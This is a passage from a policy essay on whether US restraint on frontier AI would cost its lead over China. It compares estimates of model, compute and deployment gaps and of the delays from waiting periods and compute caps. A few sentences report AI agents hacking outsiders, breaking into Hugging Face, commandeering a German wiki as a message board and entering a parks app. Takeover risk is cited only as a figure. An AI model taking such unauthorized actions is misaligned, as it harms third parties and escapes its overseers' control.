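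The last option limits risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would require that chance to stay below, say, 1 percent a month. In the example behind this figure, the risk of an irreversible AI takeover is 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent if American companies slow down as much as they can while staying ahead of China. Spread over three companies, 40 percent comes to about 1 percent a month each. Lifland and colleagues admit this is enormously high, and point out that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A risk limit would let companies move quickly when it was safe. But it would depend on judgments that companies would try to influence and that a government could use against a company it disliked.

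The group suggests introducing the options roughly in this order, with either the compute minimums or the nine-month rule but not both. A complete stop, the most drastic option, comes first because it is the simplest rule to write and check. In an emergency, it might be the only restraint ready for use, even though the China argument applies to it most strongly.

In the group's November plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies log every job they run on their chips, classify each by whether it helps make models more capable, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. In their illustration, a company uses 64 percent of its compute to improve capabilities and 19 percent to serve customers. They would then cap the capabilities share at 15 percent. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence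 explosion, a runaway burst of AI self-improvement, by a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to put a more durable arrangement in place.

The accounts alone would not slow anyone down, so a company or legislature could adopt them without accepting the cap. Competitors could then check whether a company that said it was pacing really was. The classification is the weak point, because Larsen and Dean concede that they have no crisp definition of capabilities work. They count anything that makes models more capable as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer, so a tight cap might prevent some useful safety research.

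Such limits could take effect later. IFP, a think tank, proposes setting thresholds in advance for risky kinds of automated AI research. The government would step in only if a company crossed one, by encouraging it to move people and compute to other work. Someone who thinks the danger is still distant could support this, since it would put no burden on companies until the danger appeared.

### A halt and a ban

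According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI and Anthropic briefly paused training on their new models after disclosing in July that internal models had hacked outsiders. They largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. A halt that ends when a particular fault is fixed is very different from one that lasts until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take many years.

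The strictest bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. In *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the magazine Reason argues that the bill would cover systems already in use, which would make it stricter than its name suggests. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress.

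### Who would act alone?

Restraint is unilateral if the US keeps to it whatever China does, conditional if the US drops it when China does not reciprocate, and joint if both countries accept it under an agreement. The best-known advocates of a halt want a joint one. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* imagines a supporter who proposes a treaty and an opponent who keeps attacking a unilateral pause. The supporter protests that "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause", citing PauseAI as one example. Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that the goal is for enough major powers to say they are willing to stop together, not for one country to stop and fall behind. David Krueger, who spoke at recent protests for a pause, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause, then the US and China, then the rest of the world.

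Fear of AI is a reason to want an agreement that includes China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead would allow. If the US stopped alone, it would have to start again or let China pass it long before the work was done. Amodei seems to expect that good choices at home can make the risk very small, so he has less need for an agreement.

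A few people want the US to go first. *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that America should lead with credible commitments towards a moratorium. It predicts that China would certainly follow, because it would no longer have to fear American superintelligence and would face nuclear war if it refused to follow. Since the argument relies on China following, it gives little support to stopping if China carries on. The participant who listed the four beliefs in the online exchange came closer to defending a unilateral pause, by doubting that one would be a bad idea.

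The AI Futures Project also wants the US to go first, but would let it resume under certain conditions. It prefers that the US unilaterally pause AI research and development as soon as possible, which would buy time and show China that the US was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The US would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless. It would then go as slowly as it could without losing to China, while looking for ways to slow China down.

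Almost everyone who wants a federal law wants some kind of milder unilateral restraint, though hardly anyone wants a unilateral pause. All three regulatory proposals in Congress would bind American developers whatever China did, and so would Amodei's waiting period.

### Where the objection applies

The China argument is strongest against restraint that is both heavy and unilateral, and few proposals are both. The Sanders–Casar ban comes closest, because a federal ban would stop American companies but not Chinese ones unless Congress tied it to an agreement. The argument also applies to disclosure and testing laws, which are real proposals, but people who use it against them need to explain how an audit or a safety report would make the US lose much of its lead.

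The usual form of the objection doesn't address a treaty, which would bind China as well. On September 8, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." But the open letter on pacing, signed by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, asked Washington to support an international effort. The Center for American Progress notes that Bessent's remark leaves open whether Chinese cooperation would change his mind. He may have meant that China would refuse even if asked, which would be a relevant reply, but doubt that talks would succeed is a poor reason not to hold them.

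Waiting periods and compute caps are harder cases because they are unilateral and heavy enough to matter. Amodei uses the China argument himself, calling a pause "infeasible and undesirable" partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he does not accept it as an objection to a waiting period. According to the summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he answers that the US has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei and Bessent therefore agree on the principle but disagree about how much restraint the US can adopt without losing its lead.

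The objection applies to the AI Futures Project's sequence during the opening pause, when the US has stopped and China has promised nothing. Lifland and colleagues reply that China would need about a year to catch up, so the US could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. Restarting should be technically easy if companies had spent the pause serving customers, since they would still have their chips and staff. Deciding to restart would be harder, because American officials would have to notice in time that China was closing in and then order companies to resume work the government had just called too dangerous to continue.

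## How large is the American lead?

How quickly China could catch up if the US slowed down depends on how far behind China is now, and published estimates range from about three months to four years. They differ mainly because they measure different things. A country can lead in the ability of its best models, the amount of compute it has, or how widely people use AI in factories, robots and public services. The US is months ahead on models and years ahead on compute, while China may be level or ahead in deployment.

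### Models

Analysts usually measure the American lead as the time between the release of a Chinese model and the release of the first American model that scored as well on the same tests.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one index. On this index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 145 when it came out in December 2025, and OpenAI's o3 had passed that level seven and a half months earlier. From 2023 onwards, Chinese models trailed US models by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. These figures are imprecise. Epoch AI gives DeepSeek-V3.2 a likely range of about 141 to 147, and the top score was rising by roughly one and a quarter points a month, so the uncertainty in that one score equals about five months of progress.

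The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes its own estimates. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results using item response theory, a technique developed for grading exams, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points of ability triples a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek's model scored 800, about level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old. The best American model in the comparison, GPT-5.5, scored 1260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

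The gap looks smaller on public tests than on private ones. DeepSeek's own published results imply a gap of only about two months, and on many public tests the model does look that close. In CAISI's trials it came within a point of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on a set of hard science questions and beat it on three mathematics competitions. But on PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language, it scored 44 percent, against 60 for Opus 4.6 and 78 for GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

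One explanation is that developers tune their models to well-known tests, or that the questions end up in the training data. Developers also choose which results to publish. Another possibility is that Chinese models are worse at long tasks with many steps, like those in PortBench. But SWE-bench Verified, a public coding test, also has such tasks, and DeepSeek's model trailed Opus 4.6 by five points there, compared with 16 on PortBench. That suggests tuning, although one pair of tests isn't enough to be sure. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results.

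A strong Chinese release can make the American lead seem to vanish. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had finished ahead of Opus 4.8 on Arena, a ranking based on which answers users prefer. But by then Anthropic had replaced Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 as its flagship. A joint British and American government test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models.

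Percentages can mislead in a similar way. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index had found a gap of 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models. The same month, CAISI found DeepSeek eight months behind. A small difference in scores can represent a long lag, especially on tests where both models get nearly everything right.

The shortest recent estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026), which looks at when the best closed models first matched each open one. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model, had the same score as Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4. By December 3 the gap was 93 days, although neither model had changed. A gap counted this way grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release cuts it, so the estimate depends partly on when it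 is made. Among open models alone, China leads. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, about three months further back than Kimi. That supports the complaint that the US is losing the contest to supply the models that other countries build on.

Other comparisons of open and closed models give slightly longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months from January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a gap of 4.4 months using data from METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete. With a gap of that size, closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. But the gap between open and closed models only roughly approximates the gap between China and America, since some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are closed.

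The choice of starting date also matters. Scores jump with each new release, so an American model rarely has exactly the same score as a Chinese one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 describes three ways to measure the gap despite this. An analyst can count from the nearest American model above the Chinese score, which tends to make the gap too short, count from the nearest one below, which tends to make it too long, or fit a smooth line to each country's progress and measure between the lines. Raschka counts from the first model to match or exceed the score, while CAISI fits lines. Lines are probably fairer on average, but they are slow to reflect a sudden spurt.

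A bigger weakness is that all these estimates compare released models. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Chinese laboratories have unreleased models too, but Anthropic has paused the general release of its new frontier models, so public comparisons probably understate the current American lead. If an American laboratory shows restraint by delaying a release three weeks for safety testing, the measured gap shrinks by three weeks, even though its researchers had the model all along.

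Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (2026), put American laboratories six to nine months ahead in November. Wang gives no calculation, but the range fits the results on tests that are harder to prepare for. It also fits Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which found that the best open model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from China's Z.ai, trailed by six to seven months. The gap may be growing. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned in late November that it could reach nine months under chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. A reasonable estimate for released models at the end of 2026 is about three months on broad public tests and six to nine on private or specialized ones. This estimate is weakest in its reliance on CAISI's eight-month figure, which predates both Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro.

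### Compute

The American advantage in compute is much larger. Wang puts the ratio between the two countries at roughly seven to one, and Parrack puts it at about nine to one. When Parrack compares a leading American laboratory with a Chinese counterpart, the ratio is only about 3.5 to one. Both of Parrack's figures can be right only if American compute is spread over more laboratories than Chinese compute is, or if more of it is used for other work. The national ratio compares how much AI each country could run in total, while the laboratory ratio is more relevant to a contest between individual laboratories.

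National chip totals are hard to establish. Wang describes Chinese laboratories scrambling to rent or smuggle advanced chips. A count of only the chips inside China would miss those that Chinese companies rent abroad, and sales of smuggled chips are not publicly reported.

Chip production is easier to estimate, and the American advantage in it is even larger. An Epoch AI study, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), multiplies the number of chips each company makes by their performance. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million in 2026 against Nvidia's six million, and its flagship chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Nvidia will therefore produce roughly 25 times as much compute as Huawei.

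IFP's estimates, which the Hudson Institute cites, suggest an even wider gap. They put American output in 2026 at the equivalent of 6.89 million B300 chips and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000, a ratio of between 43 and 111 to one. The two sets of estimates differ mostly on Huawei's output, which Somala and Bye's numbers imply is equivalent to about 210,000 B300s.

The ratio for yearly chip production can be several times the ratio for the stock of chips each country can use, and both can be correct. Chinese companies have bought many Nvidia chips, Huawei is not the only Chinese manufacturer, and Nvidia sells to customers outside the US. But if China had to rely on its own chips, the stock ratio would move towards the production ratio as older imported chips wore out. Wang thinks the gap in compute is already widening.

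Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the computing power of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the rooftop cooling units to estimate how much heat the buildings could shed, and from that how much power the computers inside could draw. Four buildings appeared to be equipped for AI, with a total capacity of 286 megawatts. They then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time to infer which chips were likely inside. They estimated that the three buildings already running held the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000.

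That is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. The top of the range would be about an eighth. Cottier and Bye found just two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Comparing the largest sites could still exaggerate the national gap if China spreads its chips over many smaller ones, which may partly explain why this ratio is higher than Wang's or Parrack's.

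The American lead looks smallest when measured by electricity instead of chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps data centers of every kind and finds 56 gigawatts of capacity in the US and more than 24 in China. Much of that capacity runs ordinary computing, and a megawatt powering Huawei's chips produces less AI computing than one powering Nvidia's. Published estimates of China's capacity also differ by a factor of 15, according to the same paper. China is far ahead in electricity generation. According to Wang, it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, while the US has added about 200. If China could get enough good chips, it would have little trouble powering them.

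| What is counted | Estimate from | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Power capacity of all data centers | Everlyn and colleagues | About 2.3 to 1 |
| Compute of one leading laboratory | Parrack | About 3.5 to 1 |
| National compute | Wang; Parrack | About 7 to 1; about 9 to 1 |
| Colossus 2 against Horinger | Cottier and Bye | About 14 to 1 |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 against Huawei's | Somala and Bye | About 25 to 1 |
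| American output in 2026 against Huawei's | IFP, cited by the Hudson Institute | 43 to 111 to 1 |

### How a country can be months behind and years behind at once

Somala and Bye also expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia in both chip performance and total output until 2030. Huawei's 2026 flagship chip has half the performance of one Nvidia began shipping in 2022. A 25-fold gap in output is equivalent to a four-year lag if output grows a little more than twofold each year. Chinese AI models, however, trail American ones by less than a year.

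This is possible because matching an existing model takes much less compute than being first. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came out in November 2025, four months after xAI's Grok 4, and scored within two and a half points of it on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took more than a hundred times as much compute to train, though it labels that figure speculative. Part of the difference is that xAI used an unusually large amount of compute. GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with perhaps an eighth of its training compute, but that was still about 16 times as much as Kimi used. A later developer can skip experiments that others have already shown to fail, use more efficient methods and learn from the leader's outputs.

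Suppose one country has ten million chips and another has one million, and the second takes six months to match each of the first's models. If each copy of a model needs one chip, the first country can run ten million AI workers and the second only one million. Comparing their best models would reveal the six-month gap but not this tenfold difference, which would remain even if the second country's models caught up.

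### Deployment

China's strongest claim to being level or ahead is in putting AI to use. A Brookings analysis of US and Chinese strategies says the US would have the decisive advantage if only compute and the race to AGI mattered, but that China is running several different races. On the whole, Chinese policymakers and companies put more weight on making models efficient and getting people to adopt them. Wang also credits Beijing with an explicit focus on AI in manufacturing and with better coordinated efforts to spread AI through the economy. Some Chinese researchers think combining models with robots is a better route to general intelligence than improving the models, which Wang considers unproven but plausible.

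Some evidence points to Chinese results as well as plans. Caixin Global's account of the Stanford index puts China ahead in robots. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that an American survey's findings were very favorable to Chinese AI in the physical world. ByteDance's consumer chatbot Doubao has 345 million monthly users, according to Everlyn and colleagues.

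Most of this evidence is weaker than the evidence on models or chips. A country's robot count may include machines that repeat one programmed movement and use hardly any AI. Robots that do use AI remain limited, and Caixin Global gives a success rate of 12 percent on real-world tasks. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said in August that robotics was approaching its "ChatGPT moment", which implies that it had not yet arrived. Dan Wang cites a survey in which 84 percent of Chinese respondents were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share, but optimism shows willingness to use AI rather than how much people use it.

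The case that China leads in using AI for public services rests largely on intentions. Kyle Chan's April 2026 testimony to a House committee mentions education and government services among the uses of AI, but that does not show that Chinese schools or government offices use it more than American ones do.

Deployment also depends on compute, because every running copy of a model needs chips. This favors the US in office work and software, where large numbers of AI agents can work without machinery. In factories, China's manufacturing base may matter more than its shortage of chips. China is therefore plausibly ahead in factories and robots, but there is no good basis for estimating how far ahead in months or as a ratio.

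### Which measure each premise needs

The cost premise is about the US lead in months of model capability, including unreleased models. A waiting period or a cap on research uses up some of those months but doesn't change either country's supply of chips. Someone who cites the nine-to-one ratio to show that restraint would sacrifice little of the lead therefore has to explain how compute would speed research up again. A limit on releases mainly threatens sales and adoption, so months of capability are the wrong measure of its effect.

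For the uptake premise, the size of the gap at any one time matters less than whether Chinese laboratories could keep advancing after closing it. That depends on how much compute they can use, including rented and smuggled chips, and on how much of their progress relies on American models.

Under the decisiveness premise, the right measure of the lead depends on the kind of power at stake. If the danger is that one laboratory's AI begins to improve itself and leaves everyone else behind, then unreleased models and the compute of individual laboratories matter most. If the danger is an army of drones or a much more productive economy, deployment and total compute matter more, and being three months behind on a benchmark may matter very little. Kimi's test scores are therefore not evidence that a danger from China's factories is close.

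The comparison premise is that Chinese leadership would be worse than the risks of racing. Whether that is true depends on how China's government would use its power and how dangerous the systems are, not on any of these measures. The answer could be the same whether the gap was three months or nine.

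## How much of the lead would restraint cost?

If Chinese laboratories keep advancing at their recent pace whatever American ones do, each month that a rule delays American progress shortens the lead by a month. Dan Wang, writing for the Hoover Institution, puts the lead at six to nine months. Researchers' estimates of the delay range from a few days for the lightest rules to about a year for a strict cap on research.

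### Laws that add a little to the cost of training

In November 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander estimated on Astral Codex Ten what the lightest AI laws would cost, namely California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar federal proposal. These would require disclosure, protect whistleblowers and make the largest companies test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already ran such tests, on yearly budgets that Alexander guessed were $5 million and $15 million. Allowing for higher salaries, he estimated that testing would cost OpenAI $25 million, about a thousandth of his lowest estimate for the cost of training GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would matter more than the tests themselves, and suggested a total of 1 percent of training costs. Alexander added perhaps another 1 percent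 for outside audits and chips that report their location, which he expected campaigners to ask for next.

If the US can train a model ten times as big as China's best, and safety laws make training 2 percent more expensive, the same money will train one about 9.8 times as big. Alexander thinks a tenfold compute advantage is worth a lead of one to two years. If each 1 percent increase in compute adds the same amount of time to the lead, the laws would shorten it by three to six days.

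The 1 percent figure is a weak part of this estimate because it comes from private conversations. Alexander considers the possibility that the true figure is ten times higher and that there will be ten burdens of that size, which together would double the cost of training and cut the tenfold advantage to fivefold. By the same conversion, the US would lose four to seven months, which is most of the lead. A percentage of training costs is also a poor measure of delay. A company that had to wait three weeks for test results before using a new model in its research would lose up to three weeks, however little the tests cost. None of the laws in Alexander's estimate imposes such a wait, but some later proposals would.

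Alexander answers readers who still worry about a loss of 1 or 2 percent by comparing it with the effect of chip smuggling and chip sales. IFP projected that, with no smuggling, the US would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026. With smuggling at its usual rate, the US would add ten times as much, and if Washington also let Nvidia sell China the advanced chips then under discussion, about twice as much. These ratios cover one year's additions, whereas Alexander's tenfold advantage is a total, so they are not strictly comparable. But smuggling alone removes two thirds of the American advantage in new compute, compared with the 2 percent of the training advantage that the safety laws remove.

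Alexander then accuses some of the loudest opponents of safety rules of supporting those chip sales. His main example is David Sacks, who fought AI regulation from the White House and, Alexander writes, was instrumental in trying to dismantle export controls and anti-smuggling efforts. Supporters of the sales reply that Chinese companies that can buy American chips will not learn to make their own. Alexander answers that Beijing wants self-sufficiency regardless, so it would use the imported chips and keep developing domestic ones. Supporters also argue that scarcity forces Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Alexander says people lose interest in this theory when he asks whether America should pass safety laws a hundred times stricter to toughen up its own engineers.

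The charge is one of inconsistency, so the premise about how much of the lead restraint would lose could still be true. Sacks could be wrong about chips and right about regulation. But the charge does show that some people who use the China argument will give up a large part of the compute lead for other goals, such as American sales abroad, and they should explain why they wouldn't give up a much smaller part for safety.

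Other light rules could do more damage by slowing US deployment of AI, the area where China is strongest. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to assess it every year for "algorithmic discrimination" and to offer appeals. Alexander thinks this kind of law may put small organizations off AI altogether. Safety laws fall mostly on a few very rich developers, and might even help the US stay ahead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect unreleased model weights, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle.

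### Slower research with more chips

Alexander wrote before the heads of American AI companies asked to go slower, and his calculation does not cover pacing, which is meant to slow research. Parrack examines pacing for Forethought and concludes that the US can slow research and still stay ahead, because its main advantage is in compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart does research about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally capable models.

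The speed advantage is smaller than the compute advantage because research parallelizes imperfectly. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments at once, but it still has to wait for some results before it knows what to try next. A common way to express this is

relative speed = (relative compute)^ε

where ε, the elasticity, says how well extra compute turns into extra speed. At an elasticity of 1, a laboratory with 3.5 times the compute would work 3.5 times as fast, and at 0 it would gain nothing. Parrack's 1.9 corresponds to an elasticity of about a half, which means taking the square root: the square root of 3.5 is 1.87. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical study of how long AI agreements can last, also uses an elasticity to link research capacity to compute.

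The American laboratory could therefore match its rival's speed with 1/3.5, or 29 percent, of the compute it would otherwise put into research, and use the other 71 percent for safety, security or customers. This result does not depend on the elasticity, because two laboratories with equal models and equal compute should advance equally fast. Parrack also suggests giving research twice as much compute as China does. The American laboratory would then use 57 percent of its research compute and advance about 1.4 times as fast as its rival, so its lead would keep growing even though it had slowed down.

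But the lead has not been growing like that. Over a year, a laboratory working 1.9 times as fast as its rival should pull ahead by nearly 11 months of the rival's progress, yet Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of only seven months from 2023 onwards. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) also argues against the idea of a lasting lead. It says the US had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion, but that this had not produced durable gaps in capability. The paper gives rapid gains in efficiency as perhaps the most important reason.

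Lennart Heim, who made an earlier version of the compute argument in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), explains that American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a country with much less can still build competitive ones. But that country can try fewer approaches and run fewer copies of the models it builds. Parrack expects that disadvantage to matter more from now on, because AI systems are taking over research and more chips mean more AI researchers. That is plausible, but it makes the 1.9 a forecast about automated research, with little support from the past three years. Chinese laboratories may also have kept up by copying, in which case their own research is slower than it appears.

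Parrack's second reason for thinking the US lead can withstand pacing is that pacing may prevent accidents that cause delays. He compares a laboratory to a distance runner, who may finish sooner by starting more slowly. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Besides breaking into Hugging Face, its agents took over a German software wiki to use as a message board and got into a parks app in New South Wales. The company has notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents.

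Avoiding accidents could well save enough time to make up for a delay of a few weeks. It could hardly make up for a year's delay, since the accidents so far have set OpenAI back by much less than that. The setbacks also fell mainly on one company, and the American lead depends on whichever company is in front. If caution did save time overall, companies would have a commercial reason to adopt it without any law, although a company afraid of its competitors might still cut corners that slowed it down in the end.

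### What could go wrong with the compute argument

Parrack raises three objections. China might pool its compute in one project when the US could not. Export controls might fail while the US was going slowly. Or the US might lose its lead by accident and let China pull ahead.

Parrack's figures make Chinese pooling of compute look manageable for the US as a whole. If China has one unit of compute and the US has nine, and China puts half a unit into research, the US can match that and have 8.5 units left, which is 17 times what China has left for everything else. Matching China looks harder for a single company. Parrack says each American frontier laboratory could match half of China's compute with a small fraction of its own. But if a laboratory had 3.5 times the compute of its leading Chinese rival, and that rival held 20 percent of China's compute, the laboratory would need 71 percent of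 its chips. It could do it with a quarter of its chips only if the rival held 57 percent. American companies might therefore have to pool their own compute to match a pooled Chinese project, which would be hard without the government's help.

If export controls failed, there would be less room to slow down. A laboratory with only twice its rival's compute would need half of its research compute to keep level, instead of 29 percent. But the failure would also cut a racing laboratory's speed advantage from 1.9 to about 1.4. The objection is therefore a better argument for enforcing the controls than against pacing, though it does mean that a slowdown should end if the controls collapse.

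An accidental loss of the lead is harder to dismiss. Parrack's fallback argument is that even if American and Chinese models were about equal, the US could run something like nine times as many AI workers, enough to set several AI defenders against every attacker. But if Chinese models were clearly better, the extra workers might not make up for the difference. A laboratory that was six months behind and moving at 1.9 times its rival's speed would also need almost seven months to catch up. In practice it would need longer, because the 1.9 figure applies to laboratories with equal models, and one that had fallen behind would be doing its research with weaker ones.

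### Waiting periods and compute caps

The best available estimates for specific proposals come from simulations of how fast AI would improve once it did most AI research. In the AI Futures Project's model, Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days delays AI progress by two to five months, depending on the milestone. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model and finds that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delays it by 37 days. The delays are this short because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

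Gould and Bostock present this as bad news, since Amodei hoped that pacing might gain an extra year or two. Someone worried about China can read it as good news, because losing 37 days leaves most of a six-to-nine-month lead intact. Losing four months would remove about half of the lead, so the cost premise is true of the longer wait if China keeps up its recent pace. Amodei could still defend the longer wait because the US would remain ahead, but he would have to accept a thin margin.

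The compute cap would reduce the lead more. Larsen and Dean expect a 15 percent cap to cause a year's delay, which is longer than the whole lead. If China's pace didn't change, China would get there first by three to six months.

Parrack's method gives a very different answer for the same cap. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company devotes 64 percent of its compute to capabilities research, so the cap would leave it with less than a quarter of its research compute. If the company had 3.5 times as much total compute as a Chinese rival that still spent 64 percent on capabilities, it would have about 82 percent of the rival's research compute. Taking the square root gives 91 percent of the rival's speed. The company would lose about a month of its lead each year, and with a cap of 18 percent it would lose none. The two answers differ because the first is based on China continuing to advance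 at its past pace, while Parrack's is based on China advancing only as fast as its own chips allow.

Caps also use up the lead sooner than waiting periods do. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) favors combining the two, politics aside, because a cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has its main effect over the long term. A country could therefore adopt a waiting period now and lose very little of its lead unless AI research accelerated sharply.

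All these delay estimates depend heavily on the model behind them. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) changed one assumption in a model derived from the AI Futures Project's: how quickly AI gets better at judging whether a promising experimental result has real value. That skill is hard to measure and so hard to train for. If it improves slowly, AI that outdoes top experts arrives in February 2029. If it improves at the faster rate the AI Futures Project assumes, such AI arrives in June 2027. That 20-month gap, which involves no restraint, is longer than the delay anyone expects from the cap. Waiting periods would probably reduce the lead less in a slower takeoff, since a two-month-old model would then be nearly as good as a new one.

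Some restraint need not slow research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan models where a company should find the compute for extra safety research. Gan finds that taking it from customers leaves the date of every new capability unchanged, so the US lead, measured in months, would not shrink. In the model, this shift lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger starts out smaller. Both results are within a percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research.

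If that is right, the US could get much of the safety that pacing is supposed to provide without reducing its lead. But the benefit depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. There may also be less compute to take from customers than the model requires, since they get only 19 percent in Larsen and Dean's example. Companies would also lose revenue, and customers might turn to Chinese models, so the US would lose ground in adoption instead of capability.

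### A lead of months and a problem that may take years

The premise that restraint would shrink the US lead is clearest in the case of a unilateral halt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which argues that a moratorium can be in a country's own interest, quotes the opposing view of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is hard to dispute for a halt of any significant length. If the US had a lead of six to nine months and China kept its recent pace, China would catch up within six to nine months of the halt.

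Lifland and colleagues allow somewhat longer. They put the US lead at four to eight months, but think China would need a year to catch up with a stationary US because so much of China's progress depends on American models and algorithms. They conclude that slowing down at home can gain "at most a year or so", while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses their estimate to set a deadline for an American regulator, who can allow about a year of delay in total. It examines when a regulator can promise both to meet the deadline and to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling. Under the ceiling, a company slows down whenever its risk gets too high and moves the spare compute into safety research. If that research is slow to produce results, the company may still be waiting when the year runs out.

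Whether a year is enough depends on how hard the safety problem is. Amodei wants an extra year or two, and even that is longer than the present lead. Lifland thinks many years are needed, and doubts that researchers, even with AI helping them, are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI.

This mismatch is the strongest point supporters of the China argument have about how far restraint would set the US back, and it comes from people who want a pause. If making AI safe takes five years and the US lead is nine months, the lead alone does not give the US enough time. Using that time would still make AI safer. In Lifland and colleagues' example, going as slowly as possible while staying ahead of China cuts the risk of an AI takeover from 75 percent to about 40 percent, which is a large benefit even though it leaves part of the problem unsolved.

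A country can also use up its lead without falling behind. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies, one ahead of the other. The leader races until it is a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. The follower always races. The leader may lose its entire lead this way, but it resumes racing before it is overtaken. Faster progress on safety makes this strategy more attractive than racing throughout.

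To do what the leader does in the model, a country would have to know when its rival had caught up, and the rival's best AI systems may be secret. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a blunder to halt AI and then resume in a worse position. Leicht prefers pacing, which lets a government choose the speed and adjust it as conditions change. A government that never stopped entirely would have less trouble speeding up again. Leicht also predicts that the "but China" objection will no longer be enough to stop Congress or the administration from acting.

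### Does a lost month cost more once AI improves itself?

Many people who take recursive self-improvement seriously think the US can safely delay now but not later. They often reason from what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the dominance doctrine, which holds that once AI systems do AI research, the gap between the leader and the rest will grow faster and faster until nobody can close it.

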